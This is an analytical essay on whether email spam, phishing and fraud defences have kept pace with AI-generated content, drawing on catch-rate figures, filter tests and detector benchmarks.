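# Have spam, fraud and moderation defences kept pace with generated content?

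## What the defences check and what keeping pace would mean

Automatic filters check most of the spam, fraud and abusive material sent over the internet before it reaches a person. A filter lets a message, payment, advert or post through, blocks it, or sends it to a human reviewer. Email providers filter incoming mail, banks filter payments, and social networks filter posts and adverts. Attackers and the engineers who run filters have always adapted to each other. For most of that history, each change of tactics took attackers some labour, because somebody had to write the new message, translate it, or learn enough about the victim to make it convincing.

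In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the general public a language model (a program that writes fluent text on request). Tools that generate images and clone voices spread in the same period. Generated content, meaning text, audio, images or video that an AI model made, now costs next to nothing to produce. It changes only some of the things a filter can check, so how well a defence holds up depends a good deal on what it checks.

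### What became cheaper

The best cost measurements come from phishing, in which a message impersonates someone trusted to get the reader to click, pay or give up a password. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves preparing tailored emails for four targets. Researching one person took about 23 minutes and writing the email took 10 more. Their automated tool did both for roughly four cents.

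The researchers then estimated an attacker's hourly earnings. Among their 101 participants, 54% clicked on the automated emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Suppose that each success pays $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to money, which is the median rate for ordinary online marketing, since nobody has a good figure for crime. Each email is then worth about $1.70. An attacker who spends half an hour on each email by hand earns around $3.40 an hour, far below an average American wage, while one who spends a minute on each automated email earns about $100. The researchers concede that these figures are too high because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into a payment, but the correction would have to be very large to close the gap between the two methods.

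*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with about 7,700 recipients at a university, and a similar cost of three cents per personalised email. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients whether a person or a model had written them. Emails personalised by a model drew clicks from 10.0%, and emails personalised by hand drew clicks from 24.2%. Personal detail, which used to be the expensive part, therefore raised the click rate in this trial, while fluent prose alone did not.

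Fluency matters more where the attacker does not speak the victim's language. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank showed software that scam operations use. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), a blog essay that draws on trade-press reports, translation tools let a worker who speaks one or two languages pursue a victim in another, and a reply generator with built-in voice cloning drafts the next message. Huber stressed that a person still conducts the scam and the software makes them more effective.

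A language model can also easily word every copy of a message differently, which makes it harder for a filter to recognise a message it has already blocked. More than 95% of the mobile scam messages that researchers collected from Reddit for *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) resembled one another in meaning but not in sentence structure. AI may not have produced this variation, since scammers reworded their texts long before 2022. Scams that ask for a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived, but cheap ready-made phishing kits were also spreading in those years.

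### Four kinds of signal

A filter can check the content of an item, the identity and infrastructure of its sender, behaviour over time, and proof of identity. Generated content directly affects the content check and any proof of identity that consists of a picture or a voice, but it affects the sender and behaviour checks only indirectly.

**Content** covers the words, images and attached files. Heiding and colleagues ran into content checks by accident when they tried to use real spam as a comparison group. Many email programs blocked it, often because users had already reported the same text or links, and the researchers had to revise the message until every program accepted it. A language model can do that kind of revision at almost no cost, so content is the most exposed signal.

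**Sender identity and infrastructure** covers the address and domain a message comes from, the servers behind it and the sites it links to. Mail filters generally block domains that send too much, so attackers have to keep buying new ones. Heiding and colleagues estimate this cost at about one cent per email, assuming a $1 domain lasts for 100 messages. Better writing doesn't lower that cost. One cent is very little compared with an email worth $1.70, but it matters more for bulk spam, which earns far less per message.

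A campaign that Microsoft blocked in August 2025 shows how sender signals can help a filter catch emails with a disguised payload. Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) reports that the attackers attached an image file containing hidden code, encoded as a string of business words such as "revenue" and "shares". Microsoft's analysts concluded that a language model had probably written the code. The filter blocked the emails on other grounds: each was addressed to its own sender with the real targets hidden, the attachment's name made it look like a PDF, and the code led to a domain with a record of phishing. Microsoft claims more generally that an attacker's use of AI leaves such signals "largely unaffected", but it sells the filter and chose to write about a campaign that it caught. The attackers had also sent the emails from a real small business's hijacked account, which is one way to exploit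 another sender's good reputation.

Microsoft looks for first contact from unknown senders and for domains that closely resemble real ones (Microsoft, 2026). It also checks links again when the recipient clicks them, because attackers sometimes make a link harmful only after delivery.

**Behaviour over time** matters most in payments. According to FedPayments Improvement, the Federal Reserve's website on payments, banks began with fixed rules, then moved to models that predict risk from past transactions, and later added analysis of the links between people and accounts. Generated text can't alter the spending pattern a thief leaves on a stolen card. Behaviour is a weaker signal when the thief persuades the account holder to pay, because the device, the password and often the location are the customer's own. British banks record these losses separately, as authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

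**Proof of identity** is whatever a person presents to show who they are. Some banks ask new customers for a photograph of themselves holding an identity document, and SmarterArticles describes a kit called ProKYC that forges this image, including false location data. A familiar voice on the telephone is a similar, informal proof. With a passkey, the user's device answers a challenge from the website using a secret cryptographic key, so there is no likeness to imitate.

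### Catch rates and false positives

The catch rate, which research papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that a filter stops. A false positive is a legitimate item that the filter wrongly treats as harmful. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge 381 emails in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the published version of their phishing study. It flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails, a catch rate of 97.25%, and none of the 18 legitimate ones. The result on legitimate mail is weak evidence of a low false positive rate because the sample is so small. A filter that wrongly blocked one good email in ten would be unusable for a mail provider, yet it would have about a 15% chance of passing a test of 18 without an error.

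A filter typically scores each item and blocks those above a threshold its operator chooses. A stricter threshold stops more harm but also more legitimate mail. A provider can therefore nearly always raise its catch rate if it accepts losing more of its users' real messages.

The number of harmful items that get through is the volume of attacks multiplied by the share that the filter misses. Google puts Gmail's catch rate for phishing at more than 99.9%, in Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender’s Dilemma*, so 99.9% is a realistic starting point for an invented example:

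| Harmful messages a day | Catch rate | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.9% | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 9,990,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 99.99% | 9,999,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 99.5% | 995,000 | 5,000 |

If attackers send ten times as much, a filter with an unchanged catch rate lets through ten times as much harmful content. A filter that catches 99.9% would have to catch 99.99%, missing one item in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, to keep the amount that gets through constant. Even at the old volume, a small fall in the catch rate, from 99.9% to 99.5%, would let through five times as much.

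Companies most like to publish the figure in the "blocked" column, but it is close to useless for this question. In the second row the filter blocks ten times as many messages as in the first, yet users are ten times worse off. In the last row the number of blocked messages falls by less than half a percent, while the harm is five times greater. Meta's *Content actioned*, a note on the company's own statistics, gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts containing one malicious link. Once Meta identifies the link, it removes all 10 million posts, and the removal count jumps because the spammers chose a crude method that month. The count also excludes whatever Meta blocks before anyone can post it. Meta accepts in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that the number of removals depends on spammers' tactics as well as its own ability to detect spam. It measures exposure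 by prevalence, an estimate of how often users saw the material.

### A test for keeping pace

A defence has kept pace if the harm that gets through, per user or per pound of payments, is no higher than it was in the years before November 2022. Dividing by users or payments accounts for a service's growth. A bank that handles twice the value of payments and suffers twice the losses protects its customers as well as it did before.

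The test has to count all harm, including harm with no known connection to AI. *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026) reports that the FBI attributed more than $893 million of American losses in 2025 to AI-related crime. That is about 5% of the $17.7 billion the FBI counted for all cyber-enabled fraud that year. *Why AI-powered cyber fraud is winning* (Kaganovich and Stone, 2026) puts that total 29% above the 2024 figure. The AI-related figure includes only cases where somebody noticed the AI, and a well-written email gives a victim no reason to mention it. The true share could be much larger than 5%, but nobody can tell from the reports.

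A comparison of before and after cannot isolate the effect of AI either. The FBI received about 115,000 phishing reports in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, and ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period. Something else was driving phishing up, so a rise after 2022 means little without knowing the earlier trend. A flat or falling trend is easier to interpret, because it means the defences absorbed whatever advantage generated content gave attackers, provided that they did not do so by blocking many more legitimate users. Adaptation time, the delay between a new tactic and an effective response to it, also matters, because a filter that takes six months to recover lets harmful content through in the meantime.

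### Who should gain more?

Many security researchers expect attackers to gain more from AI than defenders do. In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) estimated that automation cuts the cost of phishing by more than 95%, and argued that attackers have the advantage only when they target people. They thought AI helps both sides about equally in detecting malicious network traffic, because software is easier to patch than a human brain. Kaganovich and Stone, who work in Google Cloud's security office, wrote in May 2026 that "the battle against fraud is asymmetric", with attackers now combining the scale of automation with psychological manipulation. Their article presents ten Google products as the remedy.

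Google Cloud has also published the opposite view. *How AI can strengthen digital security* (Venables and Hansen, 2024) describes the "Defender's Dilemma", in which an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time. Venables, then the head of the same security office, and Hansen believed AI could reverse it. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) argues at greater length that defenders can analyse enormous volumes of traffic automatically and, if they pool their data, train better models than attackers have. Its figures concern malicious code, with Google's VirusTotal service achieving up to 70% better detection of malicious scripts with AI than with traditional methods alone. They are little evidence of how well AI would detect a persuasive telephone call.

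In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing. They argue that restrictions on the model therefore will not stop phishing, but that mail scanning and browser warnings can. Engineers developed these defences over decades against human attackers, and AI can strengthen them.

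Defenders rarely see all the traffic. A scam may begin with an advertisement on a social network, continue by telephone and end with a bank transfer, and each company sees only its own part. Kaganovich and Stone write that fraudsters thrive on these information gaps. People close to the problem often expect AI to help both attackers and defenders. In American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026), Michael Jabbara of Visa said that AI had "dramatically lowered the barrier to entry for fraud" and also that it was giving banks new ways to detect it. Heiding and colleagues argued in a 2024 preprint that language models raise attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders, but in the 2026 version they allow that defence might keep parity.

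The disagreement is partly about whether a machine or a person makes the decisive judgement. The case that defences have kept pace looks strong when a machine decides using years of sender and payment records, but most of those records go unused when a frightened parent decides after hearing what sounds like their child's voice on the telephone.

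## Mass spam and the Gmail filter

Bulk spam ought to favour the defenders, because spammers send the same offer to millions of addresses and a large provider sees many copies and complaints before most recipients open their mail. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Google product manager Andy Wen in *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024). An older Google figure, which Millman reported in *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, puts spam at 50–70% of everything Gmail receives.

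### How a provider judges a message

A provider first checks whether a message really comes from the domain it names. It does this using three standards, all of which depend on records that the domain's owner publishes in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. The receiving server compares the address of the machine that is connecting with that list. SPF covers only the hidden return address, where failed deliveries go, so a fraudster can pass it with a domain of their own while showing the reader a bank's address.
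- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a cryptographic signature. The sending server computes it from the body of the message and some of the header, and the receiving server checks it against a public key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature means that the domain vouched for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to what the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the visible "From" address. The owner also publishes a policy that asks receivers to deliver, junk or reject messages that fail.

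If a bank publishes a strict policy, these checks make it very hard for a stranger to send mail from the bank's exact domain, but they don't stop a criminal who registers a similar domain and publishes valid records for it.

For years many legitimate senders never set up all three, so a provider could not refuse mail that lacked them. In February 2024 Google began requiring them for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, or 15 complaints per 5,000 messages. Yahoo brought in similar rules at the same time. A spammer can meet the technical requirements in an afternoon, but the complaint limit is harder to stay under. The obvious way around it is to spread the mail over many domains that each send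 only a small amount.

Authentication lets an email provider verify which domain sent a message. The provider can then give that domain a **reputation** based on how long it has been sending mail, how much it sends and how often its mail has turned out to be spam. Attackers get round this by sending through services or accounts that already have a good reputation. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), a report for the testing company Virus Bulletin, describes a phishing email sent through Jira, a help-desk service run by the software company Atlassian. The attacker put a false warning about a Danish web domain into a help-desk ticket, and Atlassian's system emailed it out with a valid signature. Another attacker apparently took over a business's Microsoft 365 account and sent a fake purchase order from it. That message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's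 filter rated it unlikely to be spam. Neither attack needed a language model, but both weaken authentication and reputation, which are signals that generated text does not affect.

Gmail also checks **links and attachments**. It looks at each link's reputation and its similarity to known bad links, and can warn users when they click. Millman reports that it holds back fewer than 0.05% of messages on average for slower analysis. The purchase-order attack shows how people try to avoid this step. The email contained only a few plain words and a Word document, the document contained a link, and only the page behind the link was harmful. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that attackers use AI tools to give each copy of a malicious file a unique fingerprint, which makes lists of known files less useful. It also reports that 18% of the malicious emails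 identified in 2025 were conversational messages, which ask for a reply and often carry no link or file, leaving the filter only the sender and the text to check.

A **text model** scores the wording, but the provider rarely acts on that score alone. Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026), an account by a company that filters email for businesses, describes a model that gives each message a risk score. The filter weighs that score with sender reputation, link behaviour and history before it blocks, quarantines or allows the message. A curt demand to settle an invoice is more suspicious from a domain registered yesterday than from a supplier who has written every month for five years. In 2024 Google added a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. Wen also describes another model, introduced just before Black Friday that year, which evaluates hundreds of signals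 when Gmail flags a risky message and chooses which protections to apply.

**User reports** of spam lower the sender's reputation and supply fresh examples for the text model. Wen writes that Google's language model reviews 1,000 times more of these reports each day than Google did before.

Some providers also remove mail after delivery, once they learn that it was harmful. Microsoft's *From transparency to action* reports that its Defender filter removed an average of 70.8% of malicious inbox messages this way, and other companies' add-on filters removed the remaining 29.2%. Because the two shares add up to 100%, they leave out harmful mail that no filter ever caught.

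### How much spam a model now writes

*Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a paper at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference, is the only large measurement of AI use in real malicious mail. Wei Hao and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda Networks, which sells email filtering, analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had detected as malicious or unsolicited. The emails date from February 2022 to April 2025, and most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*.

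Nobody can know for certain from looking at an email that a model wrote it, so the researchers relied on dates. Almost no spam from before November 2022 came from a language model, which means a detector that flags an email from that period has almost certainly made a mistake. They ran three existing detectors on the old mail to measure how often each raised a false alarm, and on a varied set of emails they had generated themselves to measure how often each recognised machine-generated text.

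With those two error rates, anyone can convert the share of emails that a detector flags into an estimate of the share that models wrote. Let *r* be the share flagged, *f* the false alarm rate and *d* the rate at which the detector recognises generated text. The true share *s* is then

s = (r − f) / (d − f)

As an invented example, suppose a detector flags 1% of human text and 80% of generated text. If it flags 40% of this month's spam, the true share of generated spam is (0.40 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 49%. Simply counting flagged messages therefore tends to give too low a figure when a detector rarely flags human text but misses some generated text. Hao and colleagues took their headline figures from their most precise detector and present them as minimums.

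All three detectors showed a steady rise in model-written messages after ChatGPT's release. By April 2025, models had written at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise (BEC) messages, which are targeted frauds that pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The calibration assumes that people who wrote spam by hand in 2025 wrote much as they did in 2022. If their style had drifted towards that of chatbots, the detectors would overcount, but a drift large enough to explain a rise to half of all spam seems unlikely.

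The generated emails were more formal than the human ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but they were no more urgent. Attackers also seemed to be testing several versions of a message to see which got past filters and drew the most clicks, as marketers do with advertisements. Hao says in Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers mostly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies. Hao thinks this makes spam harder to detect. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor and co-author of the paper, is less worried and says there are still effective ways to counter these emails as long as they remain text.

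The data can't show which of them is right, because every email in the sample is one that Barracuda had already detected. If a filter received 100,000 spam emails, half of them generated, and missed 0.1% of the human-written half and 1% of the generated half, it would catch 49,950 human-written emails and 49,500 generated ones. It would let through ten times as many generated emails as human-written ones, 500 against 50, but generated emails would still make up 49.8% of the caught mail, so a sample like Barracuda's would hardly change. The 51% is good evidence that spammers have adopted the tools, but almost no evidence of whether the tools help spam get past filters.

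Evidence from the receiving end is mostly anecdotal. Tow (2026), in *Banker's Hours*, describes a self-hosted mailbox that got almost no spam for ten and a half months and then, from mid-April 2026, two to three hundred messages a day. Nearly half contained hidden AI-written prose. This padding can mislead a text model that judges the message as a whole, since it makes most of the words harmless. The senders bought domains for about a dollar each, used each once and dropped it. Tow also found a leaked prompt for the generator, which kept the scam the same and varied everything around it. This is only one mailbox, and a large provider such as Google could see the same scam reach a million addresses from a thousand new domains, which would give it much more evidence for detecting it.

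### What Google's 99.9% can show

In 2019 Google claimed that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and Wen repeated the claim in December 2024. In September 2025 Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), a denial of rumours about a security breach, gave the same figure for phishing and malware attempts only. If these claims are taken at face value, Gmail's filter was as good almost three years after ChatGPT's release as it had been before.

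The wording of the claim has changed more than the number. In Millman's article, Google said it blocked spam and phishing with over 99.9% *accuracy*, which would normally also count correct decisions on legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam and a filter gets one message in a thousand wrong, all of its errors could be missed spam, which would make its catch rate 99.8%. Millman also describes the claim as covering the phishing attempts that Google detects, and a catch rate measured only over detected attacks would be too high because it leaves out the ones Google missed.

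Even with a fixed definition, "more than 99.9%" covers both a filter that misses nine messages in 10,000 and one that misses a single message in 10,000. Gmail's miss rate could therefore have risen or fallen ninefold without Google changing its claim. The catch rate also depends on what attackers send. If they add a flood of crude mail that any filter would stop, the percentage rises while the number of dangerous emails in people's inboxes stays the same. Assuming that Google counts honestly and consistently, the repeated claim does rule out a collapse in the catch rate, such as a drop to 99%.

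According to Wen's post, the new language model "alone blocks 20% more spam than before". A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can stop at most about 0.1% more of the same traffic, so Gmail's overall catch rate can't have risen by a fifth. The comparison may be with an older component of the filter that did a similar job, or the traffic may have grown. Google doesn't explain the figure, which makes it hard to use.

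The other number is much better evidence. In the first month of the 2024 holiday season, users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than a year earlier, although incoming traffic had surged. This is close to a measure of the harm that gets through, though users report only the scams they recognise. The total fell, so reports per user fell at least as much unless the number of users shrank. But Google chose the month and the comparison, and the baseline is 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so the fall could be a recovery from a bad year.

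Google could answer most of this by publishing, every quarter, the number of harmful messages that reach inboxes per thousand users, using the same definition back to 2021. Microsoft already counts missed threats per 1,000 protected users when it compares its own filter with competitors', and it asked the testing company SE Labs to review the method, but the comparison only ranks products against each other and has no baseline from before 2022. An outsider could answer part of the question without Google's help by planting a few hundred Gmail addresses where spammers collect them and counting what reaches each inbox every month. This wouldn't reveal the catch rate, because Gmail refuses some mail outright and the tester would never see it, but it would measure what users care about, which is how much gets through.

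### What outside tests have found

Nobody seems to have run that test on Gmail, but other filters have had independent tests for years. Virus Bulletin sends filters a live stream of real spam and legitimate mail, and passes on the original sender's address so that reputation checks still work. Its test from 2 to 18 May 2026 used 97,781 spam emails and 1,177 legitimate ones. The nine filters that earned its certificate caught between 99.4% and 99.99% of the spam. None of them blocked a legitimate email, though one blocked two newsletters.

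The same testers ran the same kind of trial in August 2021 (Răileanu and Luca, 2021, *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review*). Five names appear in both trials.

| Filter | Spam caught, August 2021 | Spam caught, May 2026 | Phishing caught, August 2021 | Phishing caught, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 99.94% | 99.98% | 99.43% | 99.94% |
| FortiMail | 99.80% | 99.95% | 98.30% | 99.95% |
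| N-able Mail Assure | 99.87% | 99.97% | 99.50% | 99.95% |
| NoSpamProxy | 99.84% | 99.99% | 99.22% | 99.99% |
| Rspamd (open source) | 97.08% | 68.01% | 80.75% | 54.81% |

The four commercial filters all improved. FortiMail missed about 20 spam emails in 10,000 before ChatGPT and five in 2026, while NoSpamProxy went from 16 to about one. They don't appear to have done this by blocking more legitimate mail. They made no errors on 1,177 legitimate emails, although the true false positive rate could still be as high as about one in 400. If models now write about half of all spam, as Hao and colleagues found, a good part of the 2026 test mail was probably generated, and the commercial filters still stopped it.

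By contrast, Rspamd, a free filter that administrators run themselves, fell from catching 75% of spam in February 2026 to 68% in May, when it also blocked 3.3% of legitimate mail. One possible cause is that spammers can easily vary their wording. Another is that the free version lacked the data feeds and tuning that come with the paid products, since Virus Bulletin's testers describe it as a basic configuration. A paid edition of the same software caught 93% in May.

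There are several reasons to discount these results a little. Companies can choose private testing, and half of them do, so the published scores may come from the more confident vendors. According to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam methodology*, participants also receive weekly feedback, which lets them tune their products to the test's mix of mail. Project Honey Pot, which supplies some of that mail, collects spam at trap addresses that belong to nobody, so it catches bulk mail but not messages from attackers who research a named victim. The mix has also changed, with a new supplier of spam and nearly eight times as many phishing and malware links as in 2021.

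Virus Bulletin has come closer to testing a large mailbox provider with Microsoft. Its *VB ESA* (2026), a test of add-on filters, had to measure what the basic filter in Microsoft 365 lets through. During the same weeks in May, Microsoft's filter let through 108 of 25,610 spam emails, six of 234 emails carrying malware, and none of 3,704 phishing emails. The phishing result is slightly generous, because Virus Bulletin ran two parallel set-ups and counted an email as stopped if either one quarantined it. One of them delivered seven of the phishing emails. The filter also blocked five of 376 legitimate messages, or 1.3%, a worse rate than that of any certified product. Virus Bulletin warns against drawing general conclusions about Microsoft from one account with one configuration.

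A Teesside University study points in the opposite direction. For *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025) had GPT-4o write 63 phishing emails and sent them to the three big consumer services. Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%, according to the university's summary, while Yahoo blocked 90%. Yahoo's result is less impressive because it also marked as spam 58–66% of the harmless emails that GPT-4o wrote.

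Microsoft stopped practically all of the 3,704 phishing emails in Virus Bulletin's test but let through 96% of the 63 in the Teesside test. Differences between consumer Outlook and business Microsoft 365 may explain part of the gap, but I suspect most of it comes from who sent the mail. Virus Bulletin's phishing came from working criminals, through servers and links that had often been used to attack other people already. A researcher's test email has no such history, so a filter has little to judge except the words. If that is right, the Teesside test shows that the text check is weak by itself, and Virus Bulletin's shows that the other checks usually make up for it. The exception is a criminal who can look like the researcher by using a clean sender and sending only a handful of messages, which is more typical of targeted fraud than of spam. The next section covers how well detectors do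 with only the text.

Yahoo's result is also a reminder that providers choose how strict to make their filters. Microsoft (2022) reported an SE Labs test from before ChatGPT in which its Defender filter blocked 97% of threats but judged only 73% of legitimate mail correctly. Microsoft attributed the 73% to the extra protection it had turned on for executives' accounts. Few ordinary users would accept a filter that misjudged so much legitimate mail.

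### How long a filter takes to recover

Short campaigns exploit the delay between the first message and the first useful report, and user reports can't help if the attack ends before anyone has opened the mail. This was a problem well before language models. In August 2021 Răileanu and Luca saw a one-day campaign spreading the Dridex malware get past most of the filters in their test for its first four hours. Their March 2026 review describes an attack they saw that February, in which attackers inserted a fraudulent link into a French tourism institute's real newsletter and the messages arrived over about five minutes.

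Some filter weaknesses can last for months. In that February test Coro, a commercial filter, caught only 75% of phishing and 56% of the spam from one supplier. By May it was catching 99.8% of the phishing and 99.99% of the spam. It is unclear from the reviews whether Coro improved its model or corrected a setting.

Cloudflare has published the clearest account of a company finding gaps in its own filter. The filter had mostly improved through customers reporting phishing emails that it had wrongly passed as clean, so an attack usually had to get through before Cloudflare could learn from it. Cloudflare then began using language models to label the millions of unwanted messages it processes each day by type. Among the most common were fake sales emails, which imitate ordinary business offers and lead to a malicious link or a request for a password. Analysts used the labels to collect examples,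 including borderline ones that older systems had struggled to classify, and trained a smaller, faster model on how such messages phrase their requests and build credibility. The smaller model filters the email, while the language model continues to find new variants.

Customers reported an average of 965 missed sales-approach emails a day in the third quarter of 2025 and 769 in the fourth, a fall of a fifth. In March 2026 Cloudflare wrote that daily reports had since fallen by two-thirds. Defences against this one type of phishing therefore took roughly one quarter to reduce reports noticeably and two to eliminate most of them. That is slow compared with an attacker, who can reword a campaign in minutes, but attackers evidently did not escape detection by rewording, or reports would have risen again.

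The figures have the same flaw as Gmail's 35%, because they count only what customers noticed. Cloudflare doesn't say how many fake sales emails arrived in each quarter, so part of the fall could be due to attackers moving on to something else. It also doesn't say how many genuine sales emails the new model blocked. These are the legitimate messages that look most like the fake ones, and a salesperson whose email is quarantined usually assumes the customer wasn't interested.

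## Phishing detectors tested on machine-written messages

The Teesside team sent only 63 phishing emails and could not see how each mail service reached its verdict. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, instead collected ten phishing detectors that anyone can run and compared how each one handled phishing written by people and by language models.

Five of the detectors come from academic papers, including the one that the Teesside team built. Chen and colleagues call the other five "industrial", but all are tools that anyone can download, and two come from individual developers' code repositories. The five include SpamAssassin and Rspamd, the filter that did badly in Virus Bulletin's test. Google and Microsoft don't release their filters for this kind of experiment, so neither company's is included. Chen and colleagues ran each detector as released, with no further training, on public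 messages from the past three years that the makers had not reported using as training data.

### What the benchmark measured

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a detector's verdicts match the truth on phishing and honest mail taken together. It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are no better than guessing, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. Let TP be the phishing caught, FN the phishing missed, TN the honest mail let through and FP the honest mail blocked. Then

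MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A useless detector can still have high accuracy. If 95 of every 100 messages are legitimate, a detector that lets everything through is 95% accurate, but its Matthews score is 0. The score is easiest to interpret when a test has equal numbers of phishing and legitimate messages and the detector makes both kinds of error equally often. In that case, a score of 0.8 means 90% of its verdicts are right, and 0.5 means 75%.

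Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on model-written messages. SecureNet, an academic detector that was the best of the ten on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. On the simple reading above, it went from 89% right to 76%, so its errors roughly doubled. The exception, Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27 but was poor on both kinds of message.

Some of this drop may have nothing to do with who wrote the messages. The human-written and model-written messages came from different collections, and Chen and colleagues warn that the collections may differ in other ways too. They also ran two tighter comparisons. In one, they rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages by different methods. One method mainly swapped words for synonyms, and another let a model rephrase freely as long as it kept names and other details consistent. In the second comparison they kept the prompts and the procedure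 the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing. Here are the Matthews scores for five of the detectors:

| Detector | Synonym swaps | Free rewriting | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
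| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Email Agent | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Synonym swaps left SecureNet's score close to its score on human-written phishing. Free rewriting lowered it much more and left ScamLLM doing no better than guessing. SpamAssassin did better on the freely rewritten messages than on the synonym swaps, so no single method is hardest for every detector. The choice of model matters as much. SecureNet detected phishing from Llama fairly well and phishing from Claude poorly, though both models had identical instructions. A vendor that tests its filter on one model's output therefore learns little about how it handles other models' output, while an attacker can try several models and keep whichever works.

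Catch rates alone are misleading here. The Teesside detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, and SecureNet caught 7.4%, but their Matthews scores, which also account for legitimate mail wrongly blocked, were almost identical at 0.197 and 0.196. If the test had as many legitimate messages as phishing ones, which would fit these figures, XGBoost must have blocked about 72% of the legitimate mail and SecureNet almost none, so neither would be useful in an inbox.

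### Persuasion stops being a clue

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in how phishing persuades people. They scored every message on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion: authority, liking, reciprocity, social proof, scarcity and commitment. For example, an email from "the security team" appeals to authority, and a deadline creates scarcity. They then compared phishing with legitimate email on 21 pairs of these principles.

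When people had written both kinds of message, phishing scored higher than honest mail on every pair, but the gap was never very large. On the pair with the widest gap, a randomly chosen phishing message would outscore a randomly chosen honest one about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When models had written both kinds, the gap nearly vanished. Phishing scored higher on only two pairs, and on the better of these it would outscore honest mail only about 52% of the time. Seven pairs showed no significant difference, and honest mail scored slightly higher on the other twelve.

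The reason is that models made honest mail more persuasive too. The typical phishing message scored 0.70 higher on liking when a model wrote it, while the typical honest message scored 0.81 higher. A chatbot's reminder about a team lunch tends to sound as warm and as eager for a reply as a fraudulent message it writes.

This mechanism depends on honest people using chatbots too. If only criminals used them, the extra warmth would reveal the phishing. As more office mail comes from a model, a filter that treats the style as suspicious will block a growing share of legitimate messages. This may be why Yahoo's filter marked most of GPT-4o's harmless emails as spam in the Teesside test.

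Persuasion doesn't explain every miss. Messages that scored high on liking were more likely to get past SecureNet but less likely to get past XGBoost or Rspamd, and all of these links are correlations. Explicit requests were a more consistent clue. Chen and colleagues found that, among the model-written phishing messages SecureNet caught, those PhishingV3 missed were 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to contain urgent language than those it also caught, and 17 to 34 points less likely to mention a login or an account. Conversational wording made almost no difference.

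Free rewriting removes these phrases. The rewritten messages that SecureNet missed used scarcity to put more pressure on the reader than the ones it caught, but they contained fewer of the usual urgent words. In an invented example, "verify your account within 30 minutes" could become "yours is the last form we're waiting for before we close the file this afternoon". The new message still makes the same demand under a deadline, but a detector trained to look for "verify", "account" and "within 30 minutes" finds none of them.

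Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, found that model-written phishing shared more of its vocabulary with legitimate email than older phishing did. Their comparison gave more weight to distinctive words.

### From the benchmark to a working mailbox

Chen and colleagues tested detectors that focus on text, and they say their results don't measure how well a deployed mail service works. A mail service also checks the sender's authentication and history, the links, and what other recipients have reported.

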